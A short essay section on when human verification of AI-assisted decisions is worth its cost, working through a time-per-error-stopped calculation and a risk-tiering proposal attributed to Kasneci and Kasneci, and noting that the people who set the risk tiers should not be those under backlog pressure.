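### Which decisions deserve the extra time

These measures would take too much time to apply to every decision. Suppose that recording an independent judgment adds six minutes to each of 2,000 decisions, or 200 hours in total, and raises the number of errors stopped from 36 to 50. Stopping each additional error then takes about 14 hours of work. That is worth doing to prevent an 85-year-old from being sent home from a nursing home too early, but not to keep an email out of the wrong folder.

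Kasneci and Kasneci propose sorting AI actions by risk. The software could carry out low-risk actions by itself, a person would confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence on screen, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Dropping the human check on low-risk actions means accepting some errors, but it frees time and may make the remaining checks feel less like a formality.

Someone still has to decide which actions count as high-risk. A manager with a backlog has a reason to put as many actions as possible in the lowest-risk group, so that decision should probably belong to someone who doesn't have to clear the backlog.
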